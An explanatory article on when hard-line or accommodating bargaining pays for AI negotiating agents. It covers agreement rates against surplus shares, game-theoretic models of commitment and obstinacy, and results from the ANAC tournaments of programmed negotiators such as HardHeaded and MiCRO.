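# Hard-line and accommodating bargaining by AI agents: when each does better

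## How to tell whether a hard line paid: terms, agreement rates and lost deals

In automated negotiation, a computer program called an agent makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or firm, its principal. Many agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and take their strategy from a written prompt. Whoever writes the prompt has to decide how hard the agent should push. A hard-line agent opens with a high demand and concedes little and late. An accommodating agent opens near the middle and concedes readily to get a deal. The hard line tends to bring better terms in the deals that close but also tends to lose some deals altogether, so judging whether it worked requires counting both the better terms and the lost deals.

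Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Revilla and Saenz (2025) write in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart's system settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk a person signs off on the final agreement. Pactum, which sells negotiating agents to purchasing departments, claims in *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* that more than 50 large firms run $55 billion of spending through its software, and that Honeywell alone has run over 2,500 negotiations.

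Consumers have started using AI agents to bargain too. Meta says more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up its personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half of its launch in September 2026. NPR's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) describes a retired man in Houston whose Muse agent made phone calls to cancel one subscription and negotiate another down, saving him about $500 a year. CarEdge, a US company, offers an agent that writes to several car dealers at once and bargains over the full price. It reports more than 137,000 negotiation sessions, but Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* (2026) warns that nobody has audited that figure.

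### One sale

Suppose a seller would accept as little as 100 for a used camera and a buyer would pay up to 200. These are their reservation values, the worst terms each would rationally accept. A reservation value comes from an outside option, which is what a party gets if there is no deal. For example, the seller might have a standing offer of 100 from a shop, and the buyer might be able to get the same model elsewhere for 200.

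Any price between 100 and 200 leaves both better off than walking away. This range is the bargaining zone, which negotiation textbooks call the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). The surplus is the total gain from the deal over what both would have without it, here 100. At a price of 150 each side claims 50 of it, while at 170 the seller claims 70 and the buyer 30. If they fail to agree, which is called an impasse, the seller goes to the shop, the buyer goes elsewhere, and neither claims any surplus.

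An impasse is a loss only when some deal would have left both sides better off than no deal. If the buyer had been willing to pay no more than 90, every possible price would have left at least one side worse off. In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) distinguish these cases as positive and negative bargaining zones, and add that even experienced negotiators tend to prefer a bad agreement to none.

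The camera sale is a distributive negotiation, in which the parties divide a fixed amount and one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose they also negotiate the delivery date, and handing the camera over next month would save the seller 30 and cost the buyer only 5. If the buyer accepts the delay in return for a lower price, the surplus grows from 100 to 125. A negotiation that allows such trades across issues is integrative, and a hard line carries an additional risk there, because a seller who refuses to move on anything may win a large share of the 100 but miss the other 25.

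### Four things people call "tough"

A seller can take a hard line by opening with a high demand, such as 195. The seller can also concede slowly, opening at 170 and still asking 168 five rounds later. A forceful tone is different from both, since a seller can say "take it or leave it" while asking 150, or ask 195 in a warm, chatty message. A fourth tactic is deceit, such as inventing a rival buyer who has offered 180.

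Writers on negotiation define the hard line differently. *The price is right*, a guide in the psychology magazine In-Mind, defines it by offers alone: an extreme opening, then few and small concessions, with hardly any early on. Mertes and colleagues describe a broader research usage in which "hardline bargaining" also includes threats and deception. The narrower definition is more useful here because the four tactics can have different effects and an agent's designer can set each one separately.

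Mertes and colleagues isolated the effect of slow concession in an experiment where people negotiated with a member of the research team who followed scripted patterns of concessions. Stingier patterns led to more impasses. Comparing the scripts showed that the poor value on offer drove people away more than the breach of the custom that one concession deserves another. Participants who met the stingy patterns became angry and decided that the other side did not really want a deal. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) studied tone separately in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They scored the prompts of competing language-model agents for warmth and dominance, and found that warm agents closed more deals but claimed less in each.

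The cases in the coming sections differ in what they vary. The game-theoretic models concern a bargainer who refuses to concede anything, while the tournaments of programmed negotiators are mostly about how fast to concede. Telling a language-model agent to "be aggressive", as the AI company Anthropic did in its office markets, could change the opening offer, the pace of concessions and the tone together, so it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them.

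### The break-even rule

Let *a* be an agent's agreement rate, the share of its negotiations that end in a deal, and let *s* be the average share of the surplus it claims in the deals that close. An impasse yields nothing, so the value it can expect from a negotiation is

*V* = *a* × *s*.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, a test of language-model agents in price negotiation, build their scoring on this identity. A hard-line agent does better than a soft one when *a*(hard) × *s*(hard) is greater than *a*(soft) × *s*(soft). Rearranged, that is

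*a*(hard) / *a*(soft) > *s*(soft) / *s*(hard).

In words, the harder line pays only if the ratio of agreement rates, hard to soft, exceeds the ratio of shares, soft to hard.

A soft agent that gets 50 of the 100 in 95% of its negotiations earns 47.5 on average. A hard agent that gets 70 whenever it closes must close at least 67.9% of its negotiations (47.5 / 70) to match that. It can therefore lose about 27 more deals in every hundred than the soft agent does and still earn as much. This large margin partly explains why hard bargaining is so popular.

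At an agreement rate of 67.9%, the seller's principal earns the same on average with either agent. With the hard-line agent, though, the buyers' average earnings fall from 47.5 to about 20, and more than a quarter of the total surplus is lost because fewer deals happen.

With a better outside option, a hard line can match a soft one at an even lower agreement rate, because the seller loses less when talks fail. Suppose the seller finds a shop that will pay 130. At the same prices as before, a sale at 150 is now worth only 20 more than walking away, and a sale at 170 is worth 40 more. The soft agent closes 95% of the time, for an average gain of 19, and the hard agent can match that by closing just 47.5% of the time.

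Experiments with people suggest that a hard line can improve terms but also harm relations and make agreement less likely. Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, pooled 34 studies of distributive negotiation and found that hard-liners got better economic results, while softer negotiators had better relations. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, pooled 90 studies and found that ambitious openings improved the terms of a deal by 1.14 standard deviations compared with moderate ones, but reduced the likelihood of agreement by 0.42 standard deviations.

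Neither of these numbers can go straight into the break-even rule. By a standard conversion, 0.42 means that the odds of an impasse roughly double. How much this offsets the hard agent's better terms depends on how often talks failed to begin with. If only 5% failed, the agreement rate drops from 95% to about 90%, a small loss compared with the gain from 50 to 70. If 30% failed, the rate drops from 70% to about 52%. The ratio of agreement rates is then about 0.74, just above the 0.71 that the hard agent needs to break even.

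Petrowsky and colleagues also had far fewer measurements of the effect on impasses (13) than of the gain in terms (187), all from single-issue bargaining. When they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive findings, the gain in terms was no longer reliably above zero, but the increase in impasses remained.

### How much to demand from a stranger

The break-even rule compares two agents after the fact, but a designer who chooses a demand in advance must guess how often the other side will refuse. Suppose the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand for *d* out of the surplus of 100. Each buyer has an acceptance threshold, the largest demand they will accept. A buyer may turn down a price of 170 even though it beats the alternative, out of pride or because a prompt forbids it. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a demand of 30 succeeds with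 70% of buyers, a demand of 70 succeeds with 30%, and the expected value of a demand is *d* × (100 − *d*) / 100.

| Demand | Agreement rate | Value claimed, closed deals only | Value claimed, all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70% | 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 30% | 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 10% | 90 | 9 |

The best demand is 50. If the seller asks for one unit more, it gains 1 in every deal that still closes and loses the entire demand in every deal that the increase prevents. At 50, half the deals still close, so the average gain is 0.5 per buyer. One buyer in a hundred walks away because of the increase, so the average loss is 50 × 0.01, also 0.5. The gain is larger than the loss below 50 and smaller above it.

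The best demand depends entirely on the assumed spread of buyers' thresholds, not on fairness. If thresholds run evenly from 60 to 100, the best demand is 60, and every buyer accepts it. If they run evenly from 0 to 60, the best demand is 30. Much of the disagreement about hard bargaining comes from different beliefs about what the other side will accept.

### Why closed deals alone mislead

In the table, the closed-deal column rises with the demand. A seller who demanded 99 would top any ranking based on that column but would earn less than 1 per negotiation. The earlier example has the same problem. The hard agent's 70 per closed deal is 40% higher than the soft agent's 50, no matter how many deals the hard agent closes. If it closes half, it earns 35 per negotiation, against the soft agent's 47.5.

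This problem is worse when buyers differ, because the deals a hard-line agent closes are disproportionately those with the most pliable buyers or the widest bargaining zones. An average over closed deals therefore compares the hard-line agent's easiest buyers with nearly all of the soft agent's buyers.

Petrowsky and colleagues note that earlier studies often left out talks that ended without a deal, which could exaggerate the benefit of an ambitious opening. Some recent studies of AI agents report more than one score. In *E-Commerce Bench*, by Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), language-model agents ran simulated online shops for a year and bargained with suppliers. Bargaining was scored separately from the money an agent had at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best but ranked only near the middle on profit, which also depended on pricing, stock and much else. *Strategic Bargaining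 in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains a seller agent that faces three buyers. The training reward is 0 for no deal and rises to 1 for a sale at the list price, while a separate measure of surplus leaves out failed talks. A seller that closed one negotiation in ten, always at the list price, would score 1.0 on the surplus measure but earn an average reward of 0.1, assuming it broke no instructions in the other nine.

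Commercial claims need the same check. According to CarEdge, buyers save close to $3,000 when they let the agent negotiate for four or more rounds, compared with about $1,300 when they stop at two. Persistence may have produced the larger savings, or it may be that only dealers with room to cut their prices were still answering by the fourth round. Dealers never replied to 32% of the agent's messages, and Canadian Auto Dealer doesn't report how many sessions ended without a sale.

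Judging by agreement rate alone overrates accommodating agents, since an agent can close nearly every deal by giving the surplus away. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 language-model agents through the same 1,800 simulated negotiations, against counterparts that followed fixed rules. The leading models closed nearly all the possible deals but claimed different amounts of the surplus, a difference that a ranking by agreement rate would have hidden. The test also includes negotiations with no bargaining zone, where Zhang and colleagues count any agreement as a failure.

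## Bargainers who refuse to move: what game theory predicts

The calculation of the best demand treated buyers' acceptance thresholds as fixed, but they depend partly on what buyers expect the seller to do next. Someone who values the camera at 200 may hold out against a price of 170 if a lower offer seems likely to follow. A buyer who is certain that the seller will never go below 170 does better to accept than to leave without a deal. A seller who could create that certainty would win most of the surplus by refusing to move. Game theorists have studied since the 1950s how a bargainer might create it, and what happens when both sides try.

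### Giving up the power to concede

A bargainer can gain power by limiting his own options, as Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining*. In his main example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he will pay no more achieves little, because the seller knows he would still gain at $19,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now gain him $3,000 on the house but lose him $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

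This works only if the seller sees the bet and understands it. Otherwise, Schelling wrote, the commitment is "a needless surrender of flexibility". The buyer also has to move first. If the seller has already bound herself to $19,000, the buyer's bet prevents a sale that would have benefited both. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter. Signing a letter makes its offer final, but the other side learns of the offer only when the letter arrives, so both may sign before either letter gets there. Two AI agents are in a similar position if their principals each wrote a fixed price limit into a prompt before the negotiation.

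The third party who took the bet can also undo the commitment by releasing the buyer from it. The seller can offer this person a small payment to do so, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party collects nothing. The bet therefore helps the buyer only if the third party is hard to reach or persuade.

Schelling thought that a bargaining agent could supply the commitment instead, if the principal gives it instructions that are hard to change and the other side can see both the instructions and that they are hard to change. One of his examples is a buyer whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Software agents easily meet half of this description, since a prompt can stay fixed throughout a negotiation, but the principal may still be able to intervene. A supplier negotiating with Maersk's agent can hope that the person who signs off on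 the deal will overrule it, but at Walmart there may be no such person.

A bet or a board resolution binds a bargainer completely, but most real commitments only impose a penalty for backing down. In Dutta's (2024) formal model of this idea, how firmly a bargainer can commit depends on what it demands. The two sides either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible demands and wait until one of them accepts the penalty for conceding.

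### Two demands at once

The simplest model of two-sided commitment is the Nash demand game, as economists now call it. It comes from the mathematician John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), which treated negotiation as a game in which each player acts alone. Two players divide 100 by each naming a demand without seeing the other's. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

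Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own demand. With whole-dollar demands there are 101 such pairs, as the encyclopedia article *Game Theory* notes, from 0 and 100 to 100 and 0. The theory alone doesn't determine which pair the players will choose. Many people would choose 50–50, which is simple and looks fair, but a player who expects the other to demand 70 does best to demand 30.

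Which demand an agent should expect depends on who else is bargaining. Suppose a large population of agents meet at random in pairs. Hard agents always demand 70. Soft agents take 30 when they meet a hard agent and split evenly with each other. Two hard agents get nothing. If *h* is the share of hard agents, the average earnings are

hard: 70 × (1 − *h*)

soft: 30 × *h* + 50 × (1 − *h*) = 50 − 20 × *h*.

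| Share of hard agents | A hard agent earns | A soft agent earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 56 | 46 | 48 |
| 40% | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 60% | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| 80% | 14 | 34 | 18 |

Hard agents earn more than soft ones until they make up 40% of the population, and less after that. If principals copy whichever kind of agent is doing better, the population settles at 40% hard agents. Everyone then averages 42, compared with 50 in an all-soft population. The average is 8 lower because two hard agents deadlock in 16% of meetings (0.4 × 0.4).

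At that point, a hard agent closes 60% of its negotiations at 70, which averages 42 across all of them. A soft agent closes every negotiation and also averages 42, so the break-even rule holds exactly. No principal can earn more by switching its agent from hard to soft on its own, because the agent would still average 42.

When hard agents demand more, the population ends up with more of them and everyone earns less. If hard agents demand *d*, with *d* between 50 and 100, and soft agents always accept the rest, the population settles where the share of hard agents is (*d* − 50) / 50, and everyone earns an average of *d* × (100 − *d*) / 50. A demand of 60 leads to 20% hard agents and average earnings of 48. A demand of 90 leads to 80% hard agents and average earnings of 18. A higher demand leaves less for a soft agent that meets a hard one, so more agents have to turn hard before soft agents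 earn as much as hard ones.

### Fair but firm

The example leaves out agents that demand 50 and refuse anything less. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, included obstinate agents that could demand any share but made the same demand of everyone. The other agents can recognise an opponent's strategy. They take what an obstinate opponent leaves and split evenly among themselves. Ellingsen proved that when the size of the surplus is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents that insist on at least half, and the only lasting outcome is an even split.

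In *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004), a population is stable only if more than half the agents obstinately demand exactly 50 and the rest are flexible. The firm agents must be a majority because a greedy newcomer gets nothing from them and its full demand from flexible agents. If it demands nearly 100, its average payoff is nearly 100 multiplied by the share of flexible agents, which is less than the usual 50 only if flexible agents are in the minority. If newcomers demanded 70, firm agents would only need to make up about 29% of the population.

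So obstinate agents can protect a population from exploitation, provided they ask for half. But it is hard for these firm agents to become established. In the population with 40% hard and 60% soft agents, a single firm agent earns 50 from each soft agent and nothing from the hard ones, an average of 30, while everybody else averages 42. Dawid and Dermietzel cite simulations by Carpenter in which the even split took hold only when there were enough firm agents.

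Even splits are also hard to sustain. When every deal is an even split, firm and flexible agents both earn 50, so their proportions can drift. When a greedy agent occasionally appears, a flexible agent accepts the 30 it leaves, while a firm agent refuses and gets nothing. Firm agents therefore earn slightly less than flexible ones, even though their refusals keep greedy agents out.

Dawid and Dermietzel tested the norm's stability by simulating 100 agents over 50,000 rounds. The agents copied successful strategies and occasionally switched to a random one. The even split emerged quickly and lasted when every agent was obstinate, but when the simulation also allowed flexible agents, the population repeatedly went through periods of disagreement and of demands far from half.

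Uncertainty about the surplus further weakens the case for a fixed demand. Two agents that each insist on 50 get nothing if the surplus is only 80. Ellingsen found that with enough uncertainty, flexible agents survive, but so do greedy, obstinate ones, and some negotiations end in conflict. The reason, Ellingsen wrote in an earlier version of the paper (1995), is that "flexibility attracts greediness".

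Toughness can also be a matter of degree. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, modelled bargainers with a bias that makes them tougher than their material interests warrant. If the opponent can see this bias and adjusts to it, the tough bargainer's payoff can rise. Heifetz and Segev then let the more successful biases spread through a population. For one class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

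However, evolution need not favour outcomes that are good for the group. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (Poulsen, 2003) found that tough behaviour survives in a two-stage version of the demand game even when it wastes almost all of the surplus.

### When obstinacy is only a possibility

Ellingsen's flexible agents know what kind of opponent they face, but in most negotiations a bargainer sees only a high demand and has to guess whether the other side will ever concede. Abreu and Gul (2000) built their model in *Bargaining and Reputation* around this uncertainty.

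Two sides, A and B, divide a surplus of 1. Each has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning it always demands a fixed share and never accepts less. Otherwise it is rational and may concede at any time, though it can pretend to be obstinate until then. The two demands add up to more than 1, so they can agree only if one gives in. Each side discounts the future. At a discount rate of 0.1 per day, a deal loses about 10% of its value with each day of delay.

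Suppose B is deciding whether to concede now or wait a moment longer. If B concedes, it gets what A's demand leaves, 1 − *demand*(A). For each moment it waits, B loses the interest on that amount, which is B's discount rate times (1 − *demand*(A)). But A may concede first, and B would then get its own demand, a gain of *demand*(B) − (1 − *demand*(A)), or the sum of the two demands minus 1.

If A were likely to concede soon, B would certainly wait. If A were unlikely to, B would give in at once. The standoff can continue only if A concedes at exactly the rate that makes B indifferent:

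*rate*(A) = *discount rate*(B) × (1 − *demand*(A)) / (*demand*(A) + *demand*(B) − 1).

The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped. The longer neither side concedes, the more likely each looks to be obstinate, because rational bargainers keep dropping out and obstinate ones don't. Abreu and Gul proved that both sides must become certain that the other is obstinate at the same moment. If A became certain first, A would concede immediately if it were rational. B would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium.

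If both sides demand 0.6, and each has a discount rate of 0.1 and a 5% chance of being obstinate, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2, or roughly a one-in-five chance per day. After 15 days every rational bargainer has given in. A rational side does equally well by conceding at the start or later, so its expected payoff is the 0.4 it would get by conceding at the start. Together the two sides expect 0.8, so a fifth of the surplus is lost.

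Almost all of this loss comes from delay. The talks fail permanently only if both sides are obstinate, which happens once in 400 negotiations. But a deal takes about two and a half days on average, and the surplus shrinks in the meantime. Both sides would have done better by splitting evenly on the first day.

Suppose A's chance of being obstinate is 10% instead of 5%. At the same rate of concession, B would become certain that A is obstinate after 11.5 days, while A would need 15 days to become certain about B. To close this gap, B has to concede immediately half the time. If B does not concede at the start, the chance that it is obstinate doubles from 5% to 10%, matching A's. A therefore expects 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, while B still expects 0.4. A's gain comes entirely from shorter delays, since B was already getting no more than it would by giving in.

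The same method shows what else makes a bargainer strong:

| Change from the symmetric example | A expects | B expects | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% |
| A's chance of obstinacy rises to 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 10% |
| A's discount rate falls to 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 4% |
| A demands 0.55 instead of 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 11% |

Halving A's discount rate helps A more than doubling the chance that A is obstinate. A also does better by demanding less, as long as the chance that it is obstinate stays at 5%. When A demands less, B has less reason to hold out and is more likely to concede at the start.

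This reward for moderation matters when bargainers can choose their demands. Abreu and Gul showed that if obstinacy is very rare on both sides and a wide range of demands is available, the delay disappears and the shares depend on patience alone. Equally patient bargainers split evenly, and a bargainer with half the other's discount rate gets two thirds. But if 0.6 is the only tough demand available to either side, the loss from delay stays at a fifth of the surplus no matter how rare obstinacy becomes.

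### Where the assumptions give way

*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2014) tested the model in a laboratory experiment. Participants faced either another person or a computer with a fixed demand, without knowing which. They imitated obstinate opponents by making the computer's demand more often than people who knew they were facing a person. But many still asked for an even split, and deals took longer than the theory predicts, according to *Reputational Bargaining*, a survey of the field by Fanning and Wolitzky (2020).

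The theory also predicts that bargainers won't haggle. A bargainer who makes even a small concession shows that it is not obstinate, and if the other side might still be obstinate, the bargainer who conceded should rationally give in completely. This lets Abreu and Gul ignore the order of offers, as long as both sides can make them often. In experiments, though, people regularly make small concessions without then giving in completely.

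Outside options can remove the reason to bluff. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Compte and Jehiel in which either side can break off and take an alternative. Suppose the alternative is worth 0.45 of the sum on the table to each side. A demand for 0.6 leaves the other side only 0.4, less than its alternative. A bargainer who convinced the other side that it would never lower this demand would drive it away, so two rational bargainers agree at once on an even split. This argument does not apply to moderate demands that leave the other side more than its alternative.

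A market full of other partners may not prevent the losses that obstinate bargainers cause. In a model by Atakan and Ekmekci, a bargainer can leave to find somebody else, who may also be obstinate. When search costs are close to zero and both sides of the market are equally crowded, nobody concedes at the start. With demands of 0.6, the two sides together get only 0.8. It is unclear whether the loss would shrink if bargainers could choose among more demands.

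A mediator can shorten the standoff by asking each side privately whether it would accept a compromise and announcing the deal only if both say yes. Fanning found that this helps only if the mediator sometimes stays silent even after both accept. If silence always meant that the other side had refused, a flexible party that had accepted would conclude that its opponent was obstinate and give in, so each side would gain by refusing.

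The model's most demanding assumption is that each side correctly predicts how the other will behave. Wolitzky calculated that a bargainer can guarantee itself 1 / (1 − ln *z*) against a rational opponent with almost any beliefs, where *z* is the chance that the bargainer is bound to its announced demands. The guarantee is 0.25 when that chance is 5% and 0.30 when it is 10%. To secure it, the bargainer first demands exactly that amount, then raises the demand to make up for each delay. These guarantees are much lower than the 0.4 and 0.5 in the worked example, so a good part of the predicted payoff depends on both sides understanding the game in the same way.

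### Agents whose instructions cannot be seen

If a seller agent's prompt forbids any price below 170, the limit has no effect on the buyer unless the buyer knows about it and believes it. The seller can state the limit in a message, but a seller without one can send the same message. By Schelling's reasoning, a seller with a hidden limit loses the deal whenever the buyer holds out for less than 170, and gets no concessions from having the limit.

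Poulsen reached a similar result for the ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes one offer and a responder accepts or rejects it. Evolution eliminates tough responders, who are committed to rejecting low offers, as long as proposers cannot directly observe that commitment. A proposer who knows that a responder rejects anything under 50 has a reason to offer 50, but one who cannot tell responders apart may offer 30 to all of them. The soft responders then earn 30 and the tough ones earn nothing.

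Hidden instructions matter more in Abreu and Gul's model, because a rational bargainer gives in partly out of fear that the other side is obstinate. That fear depends on how common the bargainer believes obstinate agents are. But this doesn't make an obstinate agent worth building. In the symmetric example, an agent that never concedes expects 0.396, slightly less than the 0.4 a flexible agent expects, because the flexible agent can imitate it for the full 15 days and then save the deal by conceding. A designer who wants a hard line is therefore better off with an agent that concedes very late than with one that never does.

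The calculation could change if other bargainers can tell which company built an agent. The company's record would then shape their estimate of how likely the agent is to be obstinate, and in the example a rise from 5% to 10% is worth an extra 0.1 per negotiation. An obstinate agent that loses a little in its own negotiations might make up for this by improving the results of the company's other agents. Schelling similarly argued that a union that bargains with many employers can credibly refuse a concession to one because it would hurt the union in its other negotiations. This works only if outsiders know both the opening demand and the final terms, which confidential supplier contracts would hide.

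Disclosing bargainers' reservation values could help, but perhaps only if the disclosure is complete. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Basak in which some bargainers hold out because they have a high private reservation value and others only pretend to have one. In this model, fully revealing the values leads to immediate agreement, but partial information can make the outcome less efficient than no information.

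## Tournaments of programmed negotiators: hard-liners in duels and in markets

Unlike the bargainers in Abreu and Gul's model, programmers who enter a negotiation tournament can't correctly predict how their opponents will behave, because they submit an agent before they know what it will face. Tournament results therefore show how a hard line does against whatever agents other people built, which is closer to the position of a firm that sends an agent to bargain with strangers.

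The field's standard test is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which researchers have run every year since 2010. Its agents exchange offers, not sentences. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2011 edition, for which 18 teams wrote agents and eight reached the final. Each negotiation was a duel between two agents over one or more issues, with a three-minute deadline. In the largest scenario, an electricity company and a big customer negotiated how far the customer would cut its consumption in each of eight periods of the day. Every agent had a private scoring rule that gave each possible deal a value between 0 and 1, and failing to agree scored zero. The agent with the highest average score over all negotiations won. ANAC's *Tournament 19203 Results* page includes a later league in which 40 agents held 25,600 negotiations.

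### Conceding by the clock

The simplest agents follow a concession curve, which fixes how far they have come down at each moment, whatever the opponent does. If the deadline is at time *T*, the standard formula for the fraction conceded by time *t* is

*fraction conceded* = (*t* / *T*) ^ (1 / *e*).

At 0 the agent makes its opening demand, and at 1 it has reached the worst terms it will accept. With *e* = 1 it concedes at a steady pace. Agents with *e* below 1, which negotiation researchers call "Boulware" agents, concede late, while those with *e* above 1 concede early.

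Suppose the camera seller opens at 200 and is willing to go down to 100. Halfway to the deadline, a seller with *e* = 0.2 has conceded 3% of that range and asks 197, while a seller with *e* = 5 has conceded 87% and asks 113. The seller with *e* = 0.2 makes about 41% of its total concession in the last tenth of the time.

If a seller who concedes late (*e* = 0.2) meets a buyer who concedes early (*e* = 5), starting at 100 and willing to go up to 200, their offers cross after 62% of the available time, at a price of about 191. Two early conceders settle at 150 after 3% of the time, and two late ones settle at the same price after 87%. So conceding late wins most of the surplus from an early conceder and loses nothing against another late one, unless delay greatly reduces the deal's value. In ANAC's most heavily discounted scenario in 2011, a deal lost 58% of its value by the deadline. At that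 rate, two late conceders would lose just over half of the surplus by waiting.

### HardHeaded's win in 2011

The 2011 winner was HardHeaded, an agent from Delft University of Technology. It followed a preset curve and conceded late, speeding up partway through when delay reduced the value of a deal. It was flexible only in how it chose among offers that were equally good for itself. It estimated the opponent's preferences by counting which options the opponent kept requesting, then picked the offer that looked best for the opponent. This let it find trades across issues without giving up any value.

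Baarslag and colleagues ran all eight finalists against two simple programs to see how each treated soft and hard opponents. The yielding program conceded at a steady pace, and the stubborn one repeated its favourite deal until time ran out. They measured how far each finalist's lowest demand had moved from its own best deal towards the opponent's best deal.

| Finalist | Average score in the final | Conceded to the yielding program | Conceded to the stubborn program |
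|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 4% | 62% |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 22% | 91% |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 42% | 99% |
| AgentK2 | 0.681 | 23% | 44% |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 7% | 100% |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 14% | 64% |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.678 | 17% | 88% |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 24% | 67% |

Against the yielding program, agents that conceded less scored more, and differences in concession explained 86% of the variation in scores. Against the stubborn program, agents that conceded more scored more, because only an agent that gave in could get a deal, but differences in concession explained only 20% of the variation. As Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011) had observed in *Towards a quantitative concession-based classification method of negotiation strategies*, different opponents call for different ways of conceding.

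Nice Tit-for-Tat takes its name from the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated games. It answered the opponent's concessions with its own, but it didn't retaliate when an offer got worse, and it conceded more as time ran out. An opponent could therefore gain by waiting. In their negotiations with each other, HardHeaded averaged 0.764 and Nice Tit-for-Tat 0.642. ANAC agents also start every negotiation with no memory of earlier ones, so a tit-for-tat agent can't punish an opponent's stubbornness the next time they meet.

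HardHeaded depended on opponents like these. It averaged 0.913 against IAMhaggler2011, which conceded the most to the yielding program, but only 0.576 against a copy of itself, the lowest self-play score of the eight finalists. IAMhaggler2011 had the highest, 0.776. The official ranking left out self-play, so this weakness did not affect HardHeaded's rank.

In the electricity scenario, where the two sides' interests clashed sharply, two HardHeaded agents never reached a deal. Baarslag and colleagues calculated what would happen if the agents in an eight-player tournament on this scenario could keep switching to whichever finalist's strategy would score best. From every starting line-up, the field could end up with seven copies of Gahboninho and one HardHeaded. HardHeaded scored highest in that field, but a second agent that switched to it would have lowered its own score. Likewise, in the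 earlier population of agents demanding 70, a hard line was an advantage only while hard agents were a minority.

ValueModelAgent, which finished last, also took a hard line and never accepted a deal worth less than 0.7 to it. This did little harm in a car sale where both sides could get nearly everything they wanted, and where it averaged 0.951. In the electricity scenario it averaged 0.037, compared with 0.637 for HardHeaded. Most of the 2011 scenarios resembled the car sale more than the electricity contract, because the teams had submitted them and such scenarios are easier to write. Baarslag and colleagues note that this favoured agents that conceded little.

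Gahboninho, the runner-up, may be the better model for a designer. It used its first offers to test whether the opponent was adapting to it. It gave up almost nothing if the opponent adapted, but conceded to save the deal if the opponent held firm. It came first in the qualifying round, where the field was larger and weaker, and appeared in most of the stable line-ups that Baarslag and colleagues found. Its success still came partly from exploitation, since it conceded least to the agents most willing to adjust.

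### The smallest possible concession

Adapting is the best reply to opponents that follow a fixed curve, but if every agent adapts, the best reply is to take a hard line. De Jonge (2022) calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains Using the MiCRO Benchmark Strategy* and offers an agent that avoids it with a very simple rule.

The agent MiCRO lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself and opens with the best. Each time the opponent makes an offer it hasn't made before, MiCRO proposes the next deal on its list. When the opponent repeats an offer, MiCRO repeats one of its own earlier offers. It accepts any offer at least as good for itself as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.

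If the camera sale moves in steps of 1, a MiCRO seller asks 200, then 199 after the buyer's first offer of 100. If the buyer keeps repeating 100, the seller never goes below 199. If the buyer goes up by 1 each time, they meet at about 150. If the buyer jumps from 100 to 120 and then goes up by 1 each time, the seller still comes down by only 1 after the jump, and they meet at about 160. MiCRO counts new offers and ignores their size, because in a negotiation over several issues an agent can't tell how much the other side gave up in making an offer.

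De Jonge tested MiCRO against leading agents from four years of ANAC. It came first against the top agents of 2013 and 2018, and shared first place with one rival in each of the 2012 and 2019 groups when self-play didn't count. Its leads were small, but unlike most strong entrants, it doesn't try to model its opponent. In all four tests, an agent facing MiCRO did best by playing MiCRO too. In the electricity scenario, two copies of MiCRO reached a deal every time, within 80 seconds.

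So an agent can start with an extreme demand, concede as little as possible and still avoid deadlock, as long as it keeps moving when the other side moves. MiCRO resembles the firm agents that insist on an even split, except that it doesn't need to know in advance where the middle is. That advantage depends on the scenarios. Two MiCRO agents meet where they have gone equally far down their lists. In 29 of 35 ANAC scenarios, this point was close to the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which is a common standard for a good compromise. De Jonge saw no obvious reason for this, and in other scenarios the two points could be far apart. MiCRO also needs to make a great many offers, with little lost by making each one. With six turns each, two MiCRO agents haggling over the camera would still be about 90 apart at the end. De Jonge presents MiCRO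 as a benchmark and says it isn't meant for practical use.

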